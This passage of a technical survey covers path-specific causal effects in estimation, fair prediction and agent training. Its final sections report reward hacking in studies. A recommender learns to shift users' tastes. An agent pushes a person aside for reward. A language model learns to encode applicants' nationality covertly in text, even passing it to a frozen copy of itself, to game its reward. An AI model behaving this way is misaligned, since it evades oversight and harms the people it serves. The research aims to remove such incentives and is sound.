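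Detecting effects this small requires a large sample. In simulations that imitated the study, 2,000 patients were too few to distinguish three of the four path effects from zero. All four were distinguishable with 48,345 patients, but the simulated data had no missing values.

### Repeated treatments

Treatments often continue for years, and different variables may respond to them at each stage. In October 2026, Ou and colleagues published estimators for any number of treatments, with any sequence of intermediate variables between them. The chosen paths determine whether each intermediate variable receives the whole active treatment history or the whole baseline one.

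They give two versions of the estimator. The first models the distribution of each intermediate variable. Its models form blocks, one for treatment and one for each distinct treatment history in the counterfactual, and the estimate stays consistent if one block is wrong. The second replaces these distributions with regressions, using the odds calculation described earlier, so it can handle continuous variables. Roughly, either the outcome regression or the treatment model has to be correct at each time step, and which one is correct can change from step to step.

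The simulations used two treatments and four intermediate variables, with 1,000 datasets at each sample size. In one comparison, the researchers left the necessary interactions out of the regressions and set the results against those of Super Learner, which combines the predictions of several algorithms. These are the results for the second version:

| Sample size | Bias, wrong regressions | Coverage, wrong regressions | Bias, Super Learner | Coverage, Super Learner |
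|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.030 | 95.7% | −0.006 | 92.3% |
| 2,000 | −0.034 | 92.5% | −0.009 | 92.0% |
| 8,000 | −0.031 | 88.3% | −0.001 | 94.3% |

The wrong regressions' bias did not shrink as the sample grew, so their intervals became less reliable. Machine learning removed most of the bias, but its intervals were somewhat too narrow below about 4,000 people. At 500 people the wrong regressions had better coverage than machine learning, because their intervals were wide enough to make up for the bias.

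The researchers then studied 2,850 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US study of heart disease. They asked how continued smoking over four examinations would affect systolic blood pressure, and how much of that effect would occur through body mass index (BMI).

| Effect on blood pressure, mm Hg (95% interval) | Simple regressions | Super Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −4.65 (−16.53 to 7.22) | 0.13 (−0.91 to 1.16) |
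| Through BMI | −1.82 (−3.18 to −0.47) | −0.65 (−1.19 to −0.12) |
| Other paths | −2.83 (−13.96 to 8.30) | 0.78 (−0.14 to 1.70) |

Both methods suggest that smoking slightly lowers blood pressure through BMI, perhaps because smokers tend to weigh less, but their estimates of the effect differ almost threefold. The analysis leaves out everyone who died or dropped out before the last examination. Smoking causes deaths, so the results describe a selected group of survivors.

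The paper includes a sensitivity analysis for cross-world independence. The researcher specifies how much the average outcome would differ between people whose intermediate variable takes a given value and those for whom it does not, then recomputes the effect. The method currently requires the variables on the chosen paths to be discrete, so it does not cover the Framingham analysis, where BMI is continuous.

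### When treatment groups barely overlap

In the drug trial, patients who have no side effect and don't adhere to the standard drug make up 4% of all participants, but they account for about a third of the variance of the estimated effect along A→M→Y. Their weight is 2 because patients without the side effect are twice as likely not to adhere to the new drug (0.2) as to the standard one (0.1).

The problem grows quickly as overlap shrinks. Suppose that only 1% of patients without the side effect failed to adhere to the standard drug, compared with 20% on the new one. In a trial of 1,000 patients, only four people on the standard drug would be in this group, each with a weight of 20. One more recovery among the four would move the estimated average by 20/500 = 0.04, while the whole effect would be only about −0.065. A plug-in estimator based on frequencies would move by the same amount. A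 regression without interactions would look more stable, but only because it fills in the missing information from other groups of patients.

Researchers can look for this problem by inspecting the largest weights and counting the people who have them. Very wide intervals and large disagreements between estimators are also warning signs. In the Framingham data, the interval for the total effect was more than eleven times as wide with simple regressions as with Super Learner. One possible reason is that four examinations allow 16 smoking histories, some of which are rare.

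Miles and colleagues describe two ways to stabilize the estimates. One rescales the treatment probabilities to keep the weights bounded. The other uses the weights when fitting the three regressions, so that the correction terms average exactly zero and only the plug-in term remains. This prevents a few heavily weighted patients from pushing an estimated probability below 0 or above 1, as long as the regressions' predictions stay within that range. Neither method makes up for the missing patients. For long studies, Ou and colleagues suggest pooling information across similar treatment histories, but nobody has yet shown how to do so without losing the estimators' robustness.

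## Path-specific effects in fair prediction and agent training

The HIV and Framingham studies estimate and report a path-specific effect. Other researchers optimize such effects by training a predictor until the effect along some paths is zero, or by rewarding an agent only for what it achieves along certain paths. If the data don't determine the effect, the problem is bigger here than in estimation, because an arbitrary value would shape every decision the trained system makes.

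### Paths that a decision should not use

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a protected attribute, such as race or gender, along paths that people consider unfair. The causal graph does not determine which paths are unfair. For example, a fitness test that men pass more often may be a fair reason to reject someone for construction work, but not for accounting.

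Suppose the drug trial's numbers describe hiring in a Markovian model. A is now membership of one of two equally large groups, L is a career break, M is passing a skills test and Y is getting the job. Group 1 has more career breaks, but managers favour its members by 0.2 at every combination of L and M. If only A→Y is unfair, the unfair effect is +0.200. But the firm may decide that a break can fairly count against applicants by reducing their skills (A→L→M→Y), but not in itself (A→L→Y). L is then a recanting witness. The effect along the two unfair paths, A→Y and A→L→Y, uses the same counterfactual as the natural direct effect in the drug trial, so it lies between 0.112 and 0.128.

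Nabi and Shpitser fit a model to the data by maximum likelihood while constraining the estimated unfair effect to a chosen range. The fitted model describes a hypothetical fair world, but new applicants come from the real one. The method therefore predicts their outcomes using only the variables whose distribution the constraint does not change, and averages over the others.

They tried this on records of criminal defendants in Florida, predicting who would reoffend. They treated the influence of race through prior convictions as fair and its direct influence as unfair. Without a constraint on the direct effect, it multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3, and the predictions were 67.8% accurate. Restricting this multiplier to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy to 66.4%, and dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0%.

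The constraint requires the effect to be identifiable. If it isn't, Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the hidden variables or proxies for them, constraining a larger set of paths whose effect is identifiable, or using bounds. They reject an earlier proposal to delete paths from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, which they call "redefining success".

The larger set is a safe substitute only if all its paths work in the same direction, and in the hiring example they don't. Adding A→L→M→Y to the unfair paths removes the witness and gives an identifiable effect of +0.096. This is smaller than the unfair effect, which is at least 0.112, because the added path disadvantages group 1. A firm that tolerated effects up to 0.1 would wrongly conclude that its hiring was acceptable.

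Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that averaging over an applicant's own characteristics throws away useful information. Their method corrects those characteristics instead:

1. Infer the applicant's exogenous values from the applicant's record, using a fitted model.
2. Recompute the affected variables with the protected attribute at its baseline value along the unfair arrows.
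3. Predict the outcome from the recomputed variables.

In a test on census income data, the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status were treated as unfair. Midway through training, the corrected predictions were about 80% accurate, compared with 83% for uncorrected predictions and 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's method. But the correction method must also make the inferred exogenous values independent of sex, and when training continued towards this goal, accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier.

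Chiappa and Gillam avoid recanting witnesses in their examples by counting every path that begins with an unfair arrow as unfair. If there were a recanting witness, their method would still produce a prediction, because the fitted model assigns each person both an L(0) and an L(1). But the data do not determine the joint distribution of these two values, so the prediction would depend on the form of the model. The same objection applies to their suggestion to learn a hidden confounder's influence by maximum likelihood, as the bow-arc graph shows.

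Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, compute bounds on the unfair effect. They replace each exogenous variable with a list of response functions, the possible ways a variable can respond to its parents. A binary L whose only parent is a binary A has four: always 0, always 1, the same as A, or the opposite of A. The unknowns are the shares of people with each combination of functions. The observed frequencies and the unfair effect are both linear in these shares, so a linear program can find the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. A recanting witness gets two values in this calculation, one for the unfair paths and one for the rest.

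Comparing the range with a tolerance then gives one of three verdicts: fair, unfair or undetermined. In the hiring example, with a tolerance of 0.1, the decision is unfair because the whole range from 0.112 to 0.128 lies above it. With a tolerance of 0.12, which falls inside the range, the data do not determine whether the decision is fair.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data without hidden common causes. Their bounds were 0.1772 and 0.1836, around a true effect of 0.1793, whereas an earlier method gave −0.2605 and 0.2656. With a hidden common cause, they bounded the effect for people with particular characteristics. All four ranges were exactly 1 wide, such as −0.4548 to 0.5452, so they gave no information about the counterfactual decision.

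### Fair prediction since 2019

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive the best predictor whose unfair effect is zero. If the measure of accuracy is mean squared error, it is

$$\psi^*(z)=\psi_0(z)-\Theta\,\frac{D(z)}{E[D(Z)^2]},$$

where $\psi_0$ is the best unconstrained predictor, $\Theta$ its unfair effect, and $D(z)$ measures how much the unfair effect changes when the predictions for people with characteristics z change. The correction is largest for the people whose predictions influence the unfair effect most.

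Here is what the formula does to the hiring example if only A→Y is unfair, so that $\Theta$ = 0.200:

| Career break | Passes the test | Group 1, before and after | Group 0, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.80 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| No | No | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.47 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.27 |

The average direct effect is now zero, but applicants with the same record still get different predictions depending on their group, which a constraint on the average effect allows. The most common kind of applicant in group 0 has a small advantage over the matching applicant in group 1, and everyone else in group 0 has a disadvantage.

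Nabi and Benkeser's formula requires that there be no recanting witness. Díaz suggests that methods like theirs could instead constrain his noise-based measures, because these remain identifiable even when there is a recanting witness.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns other difficulties, such as not knowing the right graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) uses clinical data on heart failure and a graph drawn by experts, and compares the trade-off between fairness and usefulness across the graphs that different algorithms find. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) also addresses uncertainty about the graph.

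*CAFP* (2026) runs a model with both values of the protected attribute and averages the two outputs, which requires no causal graph. Averaging removes the model's direct use of the attribute, but any influence through the person's other characteristics remains because the method does not change them.

The demands on a fair predictor can also conflict. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) requires a predictor to ignore the protected attribute along forbidden paths and to reproduce its influence along allowed ones. The paper proves that for some data no predictor can do both.

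Individuals can also be harmed even when the average is fair. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) study the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off along a path. They describe a population in which nobody is worse off overall, but the direct path harms one half and helps the other, while the indirect path does the reverse. Each share depends on two counterfactual outcomes of the same person, so they derive bounds. In the drug trial, the effect along A→Y is +0.200, but between 0 and 22% of patients could be worse off because of that path, even if the model is Markovian.

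### Rewarding an agent for part of its effect

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may learn to make its users' tastes more predictable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call users' tastes a "delicate" part of the state, because it is hard to write down a reward for having the right tastes and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. They therefore try to remove the agent's incentive to influence tastes at all.

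A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In this graph, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to a reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives an earlier criterion of this kind.

A path-specific objective leaves out every path through the delicate state Z. The designer chooses a default action $\bar a$ and scores each possible action a by

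$$\mathcal U\big(a,\,Z(\bar a)\big),$$

the total reward if the rest of the state, S, responds to a while Z develops as it would have under $\bar a$.

With a single time step, this objective is identifiable because the action affects $S_1$ and $Z_1$ through separate arrows, and both affect the reward. With more steps, $S_1$ also affects $Z_2$. It must then take its value under $a$ where it influences rewards and its value under $\bar a$ where it influences $Z_2$, so $S_1$ is a recanting witness. In the recommender, today's recommendations affect which users come back, which affects both tomorrow's clicks and whose tastes the system will shape.

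Experiments therefore cannot identify the objective. (The sentence in which Farquhar and colleagues restate the recanting witness criterion has an extra "not", which reverses it. An effect is identifiable if there is no witness, not if there is one. Their conclusion is correct.)

The drug trial has the same structure if A is the action, L the next state, M the delicate state and Y the reward. The path-specific value of the active action again exceeds the baseline by 0.112 to 0.128. An experimenter can restart the environment and try the other action, but chance events will differ between the two runs. Restarting would be enough only if the environment were deterministic.

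### Computing the objective in a simulator

A simulator removes the obstacle because its designer knows the equations and can reuse the same random draws. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives an algorithm that applies the general definition directly. It draws all exogenous values and computes every variable under the baseline action. It then recomputes every variable under the active action with the same exogenous values, but uses the baseline results for arrows that are not on any chosen path. Averaging the outcome over many draws gives the objective.

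The result holds for the simulator but may not hold for the real world. Suppose two programmers simulate the drug trial. In the first simulator, everyone who has the side effect on the standard drug also has it on the new one. In the second, nobody has it on both drugs. Any given policy would earn the same average reward in both simulators, but the path-specific value is 0.128 in the first and 0.112 in the second, and no real-world data could show which is right.

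Farquhar and colleagues also propose three approximations, which replace $Z(\bar a)$ with an estimate:

- A policy baseline simulates how Z would develop under a trusted default policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how Z tends to change on its own.
- A fixed state keeps Z at its current value.

None of these requires L(0) and L(1) for the same run. For instance, a policy baseline that draws M at random from its distribution under the baseline action gives an interventional effect of 0.122 in the drug trial. This differs from the original objective, but it still removes the incentive because the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. When an objective is unidentifiable, the designer is therefore unsure how good each action is, but can still tell whether the agent gains by manipulating Z.

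### Barging and recommending

The first experiment is a small decision problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward but clears the way. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with the fixed-state objective takes the long path, because in its calculation the person stays where they are. The table also shows a corrected score, which subtracts 11 for pushing and which the agents do not see.

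| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent sometimes pushes the person by accident and then uses the cleared path. It adapts when the person's position changes but does not try to move them.

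The second experiment uses an existing simulation of content recommendation with ten user types and ten article types. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Copies of the most successful recommender systems periodically replace the least successful ones, which favours systems that change their users' tastes. Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as an acceptable target. They computed the success score with each of the three approximations.

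Across 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, the policy baseline slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy, which moves the systems between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

None of the approximations stopped the drift. Tastes changed even when recommendations were random, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations show people the same topics more often, which speeds up the change even though no system aims for it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore stress that removing an incentive does not prevent side effects. The method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it, and the researchers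 know of no general way to prove stability. If the content that interests a user most also happens to radicalize them, an agent with no incentive to change the user's beliefs would still do harm.

### Shorter horizons

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the same kind of diagram for a simpler remedy. They train each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later, without separating delicate from ordinary states. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control any later state or reward. This also avoids the recanting witness, because the training signal depends on only one step.

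One of the researchers' tests resembles the fairness problem. A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the training data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with the new method was unaffected.

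The protection failed when the overseer's approval depended on the consequences of the agent's action, because this reopened the path that the method was meant to close. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and its result served as the approval. The model learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the sentiment of the summary.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that their method does not prevent bad behaviour that takes a single step. It may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that overseers would not foresee. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies how quickly the protection weakens as approval depends more on outcomes, a question the original paper left open. In the limit, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.
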